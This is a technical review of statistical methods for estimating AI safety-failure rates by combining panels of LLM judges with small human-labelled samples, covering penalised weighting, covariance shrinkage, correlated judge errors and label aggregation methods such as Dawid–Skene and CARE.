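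A judge that is useful on its own can also get a zero weight. With both A and B in the panel, a λ of 0.01 cuts B's weight from 0.063 to 0.017, and a λ of 0.014 cuts it to zero. B would keep a positive weight at that penalty if it were the only judge, but A's verdicts already supply most of the information in B's. A zero weight means that the judge adds nothing, or too little to detect, once the evaluator has the other judges' verdicts. The penalty that removes B also lowers A's weight to 0.35, which loses about 15% of A's gain.

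In a regression, the weights form a table with one row for each coefficient the evaluator wants to estimate and one column for each coefficient from each judge's fit. The lasso can set any single entry to zero. The *group lasso* penalises each column as a block, so it keeps or removes a judge's coefficient for every row at once. When the evaluator estimates only a single failure rate, each column has one entry, so the two penalties are identical.

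The scale of the verdicts also affects which judges the lasso keeps. Suppose a specialist judge catches one kind of unsafe output, which makes up a tenth of all failures, and never flags a safe output. On its own it would cut the variance by 9.5%, more than twice as much as judge B. But it flags so few outputs that its covariance with the human labels is only 0.0048, so a λ of 0.01 would remove it, though it would keep B if B were the only judge. Dividing each judge's verdicts by their standard deviation before fitting avoids this problem, and many lasso programs do so by default.

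### What the no-harm guarantee requires

Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that as the labelled sample grows, the SPI+ estimate becomes as precise as the ideal estimate with the best weights. The ideal estimate is never less precise than the label-only estimate, so in the limit SPI+ has the no-harm property too. The proof needs several conditions:

- **Few weights that matter.** Let s be the number of nonzero entries in the table of best weights, with p rows and q columns. For the lasso, s² × log(pq) must become negligible compared with n. For the group lasso, with q* nonzero columns, the same must hold for p × q*² × (the larger of p and log q). The guarantee can also hold if the weights are only "weakly sparse", meaning that none has to be zero but most are very small.
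- **Small regressions.** The number of coefficients in each regression must grow more slowly than √n, though the number of judges can grow faster.
- **A chance of labelling for every output.** Each output's chance of human review must stay above some fixed positive minimum. A random sample of 300 from 10,000 meets this condition, since each output has a 3% chance.
- **Correct human labels.** If reviewers make mistakes, the estimate settles on the rate at which reviewers mark outputs unsafe, which may differ from the true failure rate.

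For a single failure rate, p is 1 and q is the number of judges. If two judges in a panel of ten have nonzero weights, s² × log(pq) is about 9, which is small compared with 300 labels. If all ten have nonzero weights, it is about 230. The theorem gives no threshold for how small this value must be, and no guarantee for a particular sample of 300 labels.

Chen, Wang and colleagues expect many weights to be zero because the judges all predict the same label and so capture similar information. This holds if one judge's verdicts contain everything useful in another's, but similarity alone does not make the best weights zero. Ten equally good judges with some separate errors have equal best weights, because nothing distinguishes them. Even judge B, which is weak and overlaps with A, has a best weight above zero.

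### How SPI+ performed

Chen, Wang and colleagues repeated each simulated experiment 200 times, with about 150 labels each time, and set the penalty by five-fold cross-validation. SPI+ kept its advantage in panels of four or more judges under both the lasso and the group lasso.

In a harder version of the test, with the share of positive labels halved from about 20% to 10%, SPI+ did about as well as the unpenalised method with small panels and better with larger ones. In another harder version, with 30 coefficients instead of 11, the pattern was close to the original one.

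The theorem cannot explain SPI+'s success here, because the simulation did not meet the theorem's conditions. With 11 coefficients and ten judges, the table of weights has 1,210 entries. Even if each coefficient needed only one nonzero weight, s² × log(pq) would be about 859, nearly six times the number of labels. But the simulation also suited SPI+. The judges made independent errors and differed greatly in quality, so a few weights held most of the information. The worst judge was pure noise, which is the easiest kind of judge for a lasso to remove.

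The error was lower, but the intervals were unreliable. Chen, Wang and colleagues used panels of eight judges to test each feature for an effect at the 5% level. A sound test would wrongly find an effect in 5% of the features that had none.

| | Human labels only | 8 judges, no penalty | SPI+, group lasso | SPI+, lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20% positive, 11 coefficients** | | | | |
| Real effects found | 65% | 54% | 91% | 93% |
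| False effects found | 11% | 11% | 22% | 13% |
| **10% positive, 11 coefficients** | | | | |
| Real effects found | 48% | 37% | 73% | 75% |
| False effects found | 13% | 13% | 28% | 21% |
| **20% positive, 30 coefficients** | | | | |
| Real effects found | 62% | 25% | 83% | 82% |
| False effects found | 16% | 6% | 28% | 21% |

SPI+ found many more of the real effects, but it also found false ones at three to six times the intended rate. A false-positive rate of 22% would result if the reported standard errors were about 60% of their true size, so some of the extra detections come from intervals that are too narrow. The tests using human labels alone also produced too many false positives, so small samples account for part of the problem. Still, an evaluator with 150 labels could reasonably prefer the SPI+ estimate while distrusting the interval around it.

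### Ridge penalties

The lasso was designed for choosing among many predictors, but a penalty can also help with a single judge. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, add a constant α to the denominator of the PPI++ weight:

w = covariance of verdicts and human labels / (variance of the verdicts + α)

This is *ridge regression*, which makes every weight smaller but never exactly zero. An α equal to the variance of judge A's verdicts would halve A's weight. Eyre and Madras choose α by cross-validation within the labelled sample.

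They tested the method on a task close to safety evaluation, estimating how often language models refuse a request. Their data contained more than 50,000 prompts and answers from several models, with human labels for refusals. For each sample size, they drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 unlabelled outputs, repeated this 350 times, and measured how far the estimates were from the true refusal rate on average.

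The results depended on which model wrote the answers. For some models, PPI++ cut the error by about 30% compared with the human labels alone, and ridge did about as well. For others, PPI++ increased the error by as much as 20%, while ridge reduced it by 10%. The relative gains were greatest at around 20 labels. With more labels, ridge and PPI++ gave increasingly similar results, so ridge helped most where the weight was hardest to estimate.

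Eyre and Madras suspect that PPI++ fails when the judge's verdicts vary little, as they do when it flags few outputs. PPI++ divides by the variance of the verdicts to calculate the weight, so when that variance is small, an error in the covariance causes a larger error in the weight. In their comparison, the verdicts varied twice as much in the case where PPI++ did well as in the one where it did badly. Several scientific datasets showed the same tendency, but there were too few for the result to be statistically significant.

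However, their formula overstates the loss from a noisy weight. It ignores that the same estimated weight multiplies the judge's rate in both the pool and the sample, so most of the variation it adds to one cancels against the other. Including this gives the same loss as in *No Free Lunch*, which shrinks much faster as labels accumulate. A noisy weight still adds variance, and a penalty can reduce it.

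Eyre and Madras point out that one open-source version of PPI++ limits the weight to between 0 and 1, which is a crude form of regularisation. For a coin-tossing judge, the estimated weight is negative about half the time, and the limit replaces these erroneous weights with zero. The same rule would discard a judge that is wrong more often than right, even though a negative weight could make its verdicts useful.

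### Shrinking the covariance table

With several judges, the weights depend on a whole table of variances and covariances, and the evaluator can regularise the table itself. *Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage* mixes the table from the labelled sample with a much simpler one:

new table = (1 − δ) × sample table + δ × simple table

In the simple table, every variable has the same variance and all covariances are zero. A formula calculates the mixing share δ from the data to minimise the table's expected squared error. If δ is 0.1 in the running example, judge A's weight falls from 0.559 to 0.480 and judge B's rises slightly, from 0.063 to 0.066. The method keeps the weaker judge and makes the weights more even.

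When every judge marks the whole pool, this is the same as a ridge penalty with

α = average variance × δ / (1 − δ)

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage can set the ridge penalty without cross-validation, which is useful when the labelled sample contains too few failures to split.

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this shrinkage in MultiPPI, a method for evaluators who can't afford to run every judge on every output. Given the price of each judge and a fixed budget, MultiPPI calculates how many outputs each judge or group of judges should mark and how much weight to give their verdicts. If the covariance table were known exactly, no other method could guarantee a lower worst-case error for the same budget. In practice, MultiPPI estimates the table from the labelled sample. With 50 labels, the Ledoit–Wolf table gave better results than the unshrunk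 one at every budget.

The main tests of MultiPPI used 250 labels and 500,000 random trials. They compared MultiPPI with the human labels alone, with PPI++ using each judge separately, and with a version of PPI++ that runs all the judges on the same outputs and gives each its own weight.

On Chatbot Arena, people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. One test estimated how often these users preferred Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The judges were two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the simpler methods, using Flash alone was best at low budgets, and using both judges was best at high budgets. Using Pro alone was never best, because its verdicts matched the human votes no better than Flash's and cost about four times as much. MultiPPI had a lower error than all of these methods at every budget.

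In another test, Cowen-Breen and colleagues estimated the share of correct solutions among 500 attempts at olympiad problems. The attempts came from ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the errors. They made four judges from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by interrupting its reasoning after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words and asking for a verdict. Longer reasoning made the verdicts more accurate but did not remove their bias.

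MultiPPI again had the lowest error at every budget. At small budgets, it relied on the 125-word judge. At larger ones, it ran the longer-thinking judges on fewer outputs and used the cheaper judges to estimate the results the longer-thinking judges would have given on the rest.

In both tests, 250 labels were enough for the 95% intervals to contain the true value about 95% of the time. With only 10 labels, every method's intervals contained it much less often, although MultiPPI still had the lowest error.

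These results are better evidence about how to spend a budget well than about how to control a large panel. None of the simpler methods could choose which judges to run on which outputs, so their disadvantage may have nothing to do with shrinkage. By the Gaussian formula, estimating the weights for four judges from 250 labels adds only about 1.6% to the variance, so shrinkage has little damage to prevent. The comparison with 50 labels is better evidence for shrinkage because it changes only how the table is estimated.

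### Why splitting the sample is not enough

Cross-fitting removes the bias from using the same labels twice, but it doesn't shrink the weights. It also makes them noisier, because each weight is estimated from only half the labels.

Shrinkage reduces the downward bias in the estimated failure rate but does not remove it. If an evaluator halves judge A's weight but still uses the same 300 labels for every step, the bias falls from 0.16 percentage points to 0.08. Cowen-Breen and colleagues show that, with a fixed number of labels, running the judge on more outputs raises this bias towards a ceiling. With 300 labels and 10,000 further outputs, it is already at 97% of that ceiling.

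An evaluator can combine the two methods by fitting penalised weights to all but one part of the labelled sample, applying them to the remaining part, and rotating the parts. The rotation removes the bias, and the penalty limits the noise. Using five or ten parts instead of two leaves more labels for estimating each set of weights.

### Useless judges and similar judges

The best penalty depends on what is wrong with the panel. The table uses the Gaussian formula to compare three ways of combining the judges on two ten-judge panels, with 50 human labels. One panel contains judge A and nine judges that guess at random. The other contains ten judges as good as A whose verdicts are nearly the same (any two have a correlation of 0.9). The values are the variance of the corrected estimate as a percentage of the label-only variance, so lower is better.

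| | A and nine coin-tossers | Ten similar judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate weights, no penalty | 71% | 65% |
| One good judge only | 57% | 57% |
| Average of all ten verdicts, one weight | 101% | 53% |

When one judge is good and many others are no better than a coin toss, the evaluator should find the good one and ignore the rest. The lasso suits this case because it can set weights to exactly zero. Averaging does very badly because it gives the good judge no more weight than each of the useless ones.

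When there are many similar judges, averaging them is best, because each makes a few errors that the others don't, and these partly cancel. A lasso tends to keep one or two of the judges and discard the others, and it could keep different ones if the labelled sample were slightly different. Discarding judges reduces precision only slightly when they are nearly identical, but it gives up the benefit of averaging.

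Ridge and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage come close to averaging when judges are similar. Suppose the evaluator puts the ten similar judges' verdicts on the same scale and applies a ridge penalty with α = 0.5. The penalty keeps 95% of the weight on what the judges have in common but only 17% of the weight on their differences, which are the hardest part to estimate. If the ten judges were unrelated, the same penalty would keep 67% of every judge's weight, whether the judge was good or useless, so ridge is a poor way to remove useless judges.

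*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) finds that dropping the least accurate judges before fitting any weights can make the combined estimate worse. The study used four benchmarks where the task is to pick the better of two answers, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Keeping only the five most accurate judges raised the error in the panel's combined probabilities, measured against the correct answers, by between 19% and 123% compared with keeping them all.

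Li's method could handle so many judges because it was heavily simplified. It set each judge's weight from its own record of right and wrong verdicts and ignored correlations between judges. It also added one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong one to each record, which pulls the weight of any judge with a short record towards zero. A final step then corrected the combined probabilities using a few more fitted numbers.

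The benefit of keeping every judge was smallest in panels whose judges were redundant. The differences were also small in absolute terms, because even the five-judge panels gave the correct answers very high probabilities. Li predicted individual answers, with no rare class comparable to safety failures. An evaluator could apply the idea to a failure rate by treating the panel's combined probability as a single judge's verdict and giving it one weight. The evaluator would fit the combination and the weight on separate labels.

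Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, also found that simple combinations usually work best when labels are limited. They compared averages, ridge-weighted sums and similar methods with a far more flexible method that estimates a separate value for every possible pattern of verdicts. Seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 patterns. Across four benchmarks and several numbers of labels, the simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The flexible method did well on synthetic data in which the correct label depended on a particular combination of six judges' verdicts, but only with enough labels to cover the patterns.

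Trying several methods and keeping the best one also uses up labels. Zhu and colleagues set aside separate labels for that choice, because the more candidates an evaluator compares, the more likely the winner was just lucky. Part of the choice can be made without human labels, because the judges' verdicts on the 10,000 outputs in the pool already show how similar the judges are. Human labels are needed only to find out which judges are good.

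## How much independent information does a panel of LLM judges hold?

Evaluators add judges so that one can catch what another misses, but this works only if the judges make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. In the tests described below, nine judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would, and 32 judges provided no more than that.

### Why more votes should help

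The argument for large panels goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote of independent voters, each right more than half the time, becomes more accurate as the group grows, with its accuracy approaching 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 90% of the time.

If the theorem applied to safety judges, evaluators would hardly need human labels. A majority vote of nine independent judges, each as good as judge A, would catch 98% of unsafe outputs, compared with 80% for A alone, and would almost never flag a safe one. The panel would report a failure rate of 4.9%, close to the true 5%, whereas A alone reports 6.85%.

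Judges are independent here if, among outputs with the same true label, a mistake by one judge makes a mistake by another no more likely. Good judges can meet this condition and still agree often, because each is usually right. Language models may not meet it, since they learn from overlapping text, have similar designs and often receive the same prompt.

Suppose every judge misses the same tenth of unsafe outputs, and each independently catches eight-ninths of the rest. Each judge then catches 80% of unsafe outputs, but a majority vote can catch at most 90%, however many judges there are.

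### The effective number of judges

Survey researchers have a similar problem. Ten interviews on one street tell a pollster less than ten interviews spread across a country, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 converts such a sample into an equivalent number of independent observations. For K judges it reads:

effective number of judges = K / (1 + (K − 1) × mean error correlation)

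To find the mean error correlation, the evaluator needs outputs with known labels. Each judge gets a 1 for each output it misjudged and a 0 for each one it judged correctly. The evaluator then calculates the correlation between each pair of judges' records and averages the results.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging K independent errors of equal variance divides the variance by K. Correlation between the errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (K − 1) × mean correlation. Dividing K by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent judges. For nine judges with a mean error correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18.

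| Judges (K) | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 32 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

As the panel grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1 divided by the correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.2 therefore have a higher effective number than any number of judges with a correlation of 0.391. The effective number does not measure accuracy, though, so a panel of poor judges can score high if their errors are unrelated.

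### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli (2026) measured the correlation of 0.391 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using a panel of nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was natural-language inference. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

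To see how much the shared errors weakened the panel, Kohli simulated a panel whose members had the same error rates as the real judges on easy, medium and hard items but made their errors independently. Another test used RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
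| Majority vote if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Shortfall | 22.0 points | 14.0 points | 7.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On the three inference datasets, the panel fell 8 to 22 points short of what independent judges would have achieved. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by a margin that chance could easily explain. On the other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

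All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimity was still somewhat informative, because the majority was wrong 37% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

Choosing models from different developers barely helped. Pairs from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the models' answers more random left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) raised the mean correlation to 0.456 and lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy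 to 69.2%.

Removing one judge sometimes improved the vote. When Kohli removed Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy on MNLI rose by 1.3 points, and it rose by less when any one of five other judges was removed instead. The 1.3-point gain is the largest of nine comparisons and has a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.6 points, so some of it is probably luck. But if judges this good were independent, removing one should normally lower accuracy.

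None of these tasks is a safety evaluation, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The inference items are unusually ambiguous. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. Ambiguity alone can lower the effective number. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing at random from the 100 human labels for each item. Although the draws were independent, these panels had an effective number of only 4.0 to 5.8.

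Still, ambiguity does not explain most of the overlap in the judges' errors. The Kish formula gives a mean error correlation of 0.33 to 0.39 for the judges, compared with 0.08 to 0.16 for the simulated people. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges counted as only 2.67 independent judges.

### Larger panels and a different kind of judge

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three inference tasks and found an effective number of 1.97 to 2.23. They then had another panel of 32 decide whether each of 1,000 online comments was toxic, a task closer to safety evaluation. At least 50 people had rated each comment. The effective number was 1.68, which implies a mean error correlation of about 0.58. They had chosen equal numbers of comments from five toxicity levels, so the sample probably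 contained more borderline cases than an ordinary pool, which makes shared errors more likely.

Li and colleagues also looked for better panels of five or seven judges by starting with the most accurate individual judges and replacing one or two of them. On each of the four datasets, at least one replacement raised the accuracy of the vote, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and made the judges' errors more varied. The judges removed ranked among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The strongest judges had largely duplicated one another's verdicts. Because the panels were chosen and scored on the same items, the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

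A judge with a different design might give more independent verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider) with three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. All five judges applied the same written criteria to material from seven public benchmarks, including student essays, dialogues and chatbot answers to health questions.

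The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, but they made many of the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded ratings and looked up the three LLM judges' verdicts on the same texts. Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be about 50.3%, based on how often each LLM gave that answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors, and no jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

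Some of these shared errors may reflect the human labels. On texts with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on texts where the raters disagreed. The raters also had instructions that the judges did not have. Errors overlapped less on the yes-or-no health criteria, which are more like safety verdicts. There the LLM judges repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, against 24.8% expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges can also share errors with the model they are testing.

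### What a panel is still good for

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They replaced GPT-4, which most evaluators then used as their only judge, with three smaller models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5), at less than a seventh of the cost. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the panel's agreement with human reviewers (Cohen's kappa) was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. Much of this gap came from GPT-4's prompt, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725.

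The panel did about as well as its best member, scoring higher on two of three question-answering datasets, by 0.014 and 0.004, and lower on the third, by 0.006. The best member was not always the same model, and an evaluator needs human labels to identify it. The panel can be used without knowing which member is best. Kohli's panel also did better than a judge picked at random, with 72.0% accuracy on MNLI against an average of 67.5% for its members.

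A mixed panel also limits favouritism. In one test by Verga and colleagues, each model that also served as a judge scored itself more generously, relative to the human score, than the other judges did. Pooling the verdicts reduced this effect. On another dataset, the panel's errors varied less across the tested models than any single judge's did.

### Aggregation without human labels

Several methods try to improve on the majority vote using only the judges' verdicts. Dawid and Skene published the classic one in 1979. For yes-or-no safety verdicts, it works as follows:

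1. Use the majority vote as a first guess at the true label of each output.
2. Treat these guesses as true, and estimate the failure rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use the estimates to recalculate the probability that each output is unsafe, with more weight on the judges that seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The method assumes that judges err independently given the true label, which lets the evaluator infer each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of the eight must add up to 100%, so the pool supplies seven separate numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the failure rate. The evaluator must also assume that the judges are right more often than wrong, because reversing every true label and every judge's accuracy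 would produce the same shares.

Allowing for shared errors adds unknowns to the model, so the data may no longer determine a single answer. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, describe this problem for medical and veterinary tests, where the same method is common. More tests provide more patterns of results, but the dependence between tests can still be hard to estimate. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated four or five tests and used penalties to shrink unneeded dependence terms towards zero. The penalties worked reasonably well when tests shared errors only among people with the disease, but the calculations often failed to converge when the dependence was more complex.

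*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, another simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth did.

The Dawid–Skene method has a mixed record with LLM judges. In Kohli's tests, it scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the majority vote's 72.0%. On AlphaNLI it scored 89.5%, slightly above the majority vote but below the best single judge. The method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it can give judges more weight for making the same errors.

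Adding judges does not necessarily solve this. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a method that assumes independence can keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges are added, even if every judge is better than chance. Their example resembles a safety panel whose votes are scattered on safe outputs but largely agree on unsafe ones, usually on the right verdict and sometimes on the wrong one. When the votes agree on the wrong verdict, a method that assumes independence treats them as overwhelming evidence for it. With enough judges, a method that accounted for this pattern could identify nearly every unsafe output from the agreement itself, but it would first have to learn the pattern.

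*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of independence. It assumes that a few hidden factors influence the judges' scores. One is true quality, and the others are *confounders*, such as a preference for long answers. CARE analyses how the scores vary together and separates links between particular judges from factors that affect the whole panel. It usually treats the strongest panel-wide factor as quality.

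Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of CARE on six classification and preference datasets, using 11 to 20 small models as judges. One version or the other had the highest accuracy on five of them. On toxic comments, the better version scored 77.8% and the majority vote 69.1%. On the sixth dataset, where the judges had to pick the safer of two answers, the better version of CARE scored 73.1%, slightly below an older method called MACE at 73.5%. The majority vote scored 69.8%, the other version of CARE 69.0%, and Dawid–Skene 54.8%, little better than guessing. The better version of CARE varied between datasets, and an evaluator without human labels could not have checked which to use.

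The rule for finding the quality factor can also fail. If the judges' scores depend more on polite tone than on danger, CARE would measure politeness instead of safety. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when the rule is in doubt.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) keeps the assumption of independence but estimates fewer values. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene estimates 20 probabilities for each judge, while AGORA estimates about five values because it uses the order of the scale and assumes that better items tend to get higher ratings. It also uses ratings on one criterion, such as coherence, to improve estimates on related ones. In tests on summaries, dialogue and translation with only 50 items each, its scores had a higher rank correlation with human ratings than Dawid–Skene's or a simple average, though the gains over the average were modest,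 between 0.009 and 0.027.

AGORA's main advantage disappears when the failure rate is based on yes-or-no verdicts. Ahn proves that with only two categories, the basic model behind AGORA needs as many items as Dawid–Skene. The tests measured only whether the methods ranked items correctly. If all the judges were too lenient by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same but the estimated failure rate would be too low. Ahn acknowledges that the combined scores inherit any bias all the judges share.

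### Why agreement cannot reveal a common error

Judges can agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with human standards. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On ratings of how acceptable the language was, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.36 with one another, as did the human raters' scores, but the correlation between judges and humans was only 0.21. On a criterion with checkable requirements, the correlation between judges and humans was 0.42, close to the 0.47 between humans. Averaging more judges moved the average score closer to what the judges had in common, but no closer to the human ratings.

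The verdicts alone cannot show which kind of agreement a panel has. Imagine two pools of 10,000 outputs. In the first, 500 outputs are unsafe, and each judge catches 80% of them. The second is identical except that 100 more outputs are unsafe in a way that no judge detects. The judges treat these 100 exactly like safe outputs, so each pattern of verdicts is equally common in both pools.

Any method that uses only the verdicts must therefore give the same failure rate for both pools, although the true rates are 5% and 6%. It must also give each judge the same sensitivity in both pools, although a judge that catches 80% of unsafe outputs in the first catches only about 67% in the second. More outputs or more judges with the same blind spot would not help. The evaluator needs labels from outside the panel. A random sample of 300 outputs from the second pool would contain about three of the hidden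 failures.

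## Does the protection hold when judges make the same errors?

Judges that share errors do not bias a corrected estimate, but they improve it less than independent judges do. Shared errors only reduce the gain from combining good judges, but they can turn it into a loss when the judges are weak and there are few labels. They sometimes help, because the evaluator can subtract one judge's error from another's. All of this assumes that the labelled sample is random, correctly labelled, and large enough to contain the shared errors in roughly their true proportion.

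### Why shared errors do not bias the estimate

The proof that the corrected estimate is unbiased assumes nothing about how the judges' errors are related, so it holds however strongly they correlate.

Suppose nine judges all wrongly flag safe answers about medicine doses, which make up 2% of the pool. Each judge's flag rate is then 2 points too high in the pool and, on average, 2 points too high in the sample. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the error for all nine judges, while a majority vote would keep it.

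Chance variation between samples remains after the subtraction. A sample of 300 contains, on average, six answers that all nine judges get wrong, but one sample might contain ten. All nine sample rates would then rise by 1.3 points, and averaging them would not reduce the error. If each judge made its own mistakes, some rates would be too high and others too low, so averaging would partly cancel the errors.

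Wrong beliefs about the correlations do not cause bias either. Cowen-Breen and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased even if the covariance table is badly wrong, provided the evaluator did not compute it from the labels being adjusted. This is an advantage over methods such as Dawid–Skene, where a false assumption of independence directly biases the estimated failure rate.

In the test on mathematical solutions, the judge's raw verdicts became more biased the longer it reasoned, but even PPI++ with a single judge corrected this bias.

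### How much a panel of similar judges explains

The gain depends on R², the share of variation in the human labels that the judges explain. R² has a simple formula when all K judges are equally good. Let ρ be each judge's correlation with the human labels and r the correlation between any two judges' verdicts.

1. The judges are interchangeable, so their best weights are equal, and the evaluator can treat their average verdict as a single judge.
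2. The average has the same covariance with the human labels as each judge has alone.
3. The variance of the average is one judge's variance multiplied by (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.
4. A squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by both variances, so dividing ρ² by the factor in step 3 gives the explained share.

explained share = K × ρ² / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

This is a special case of the general gain formula in Shan and colleagues. For judges as good as A, ρ² is 0.44. If r is 0.6, one judge explains 44% of the variation, three explain 60% and nine explain 68%. As the panel grows, the share approaches ρ²/r, which is 73%. If the judges err independently given the truth, r is 0.44, so nine judges explain 88% and the share approaches 100% as more are added.

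The r in this formula is not the error correlation in the Kish formula. Two good judges usually give the same verdict because both are usually right, so their verdicts correlate even if their mistakes are unrelated. For equally good judges,

r = ρ² + (1 − ρ²) × φ

where φ is the correlation between their verdicts among outputs with the same true label. The first part comes from tracking the truth and the second from shared errors. For judges like A, φ is close to the Kish error correlation. The table converts one into the other, assuming that errors overlap equally strongly among safe and unsafe outputs.

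| Error correlation (Kish) | Verdict correlation (r) | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (independent given the truth) | 0.44 | 44% | 70% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.31 | 0.60 | 44% | 60% | 68% | 73% |
| 0.39 | 0.65 | 44% | 57% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.58 | 0.76 | 44% | 52% | 56% | 58% |

Kohli measured the error correlation of 0.39 on MNLI, and the toxic-comment panel of Li and colleagues implies the correlation of 0.58. An evaluator who put 0.391 into the formula as r would conclude that nine judges explain 96% of the variation, more than independent judges could, and that a large enough panel would explain 113%.

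With an error correlation of 0.39, 300 human labels combined with nine judges give an estimate as precise as about 800 human labels alone. With one judge, the equivalent is 525 labels, and with nine independent judges it would be about 2,000. The nine correlated judges therefore improve precision as much as 2.3 independent ones would. This is close to Kohli's figure of 2.18, although Kohli was measuring votes rather than a corrected estimate.

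Real panels seem to reach a ceiling. Li and colleagues measured how far the average verdict of 32 judges was from the spread of human labels on each item, then extended the curve to larger panels of similar judges. On the three inference tasks, the 32 judges already had 94% to 96% of the effective size that an unlimited number would reach. The wine test by Shan and colleagues shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Combining GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek gave about the same precision as PPI++ with GPT-4o alone, so the other two models added almost nothing. Shan and colleagues count this as a success because the method matched the best judge without anyone having to identify it beforehand.

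### When shared errors cause a net loss

The loss factor from estimating K weights depends on the number of weights and the number of labels, not on how the judges' verdicts correlate. Shared errors therefore reduce the benefit of a panel without changing this loss factor.

A panel of good judges stays well above the break-even point even when the judges are nearly identical. Nine near-copies of judge A still explain at least 44% of the variation, and by the Gaussian formula the panel needs only 3% to break even with 300 labels and 19% with 50. Beating A alone is a stricter test. With a separate weight for each judge, the nine judges pass it unless r is above about 0.96 with 300 labels, or about 0.80 with 50.

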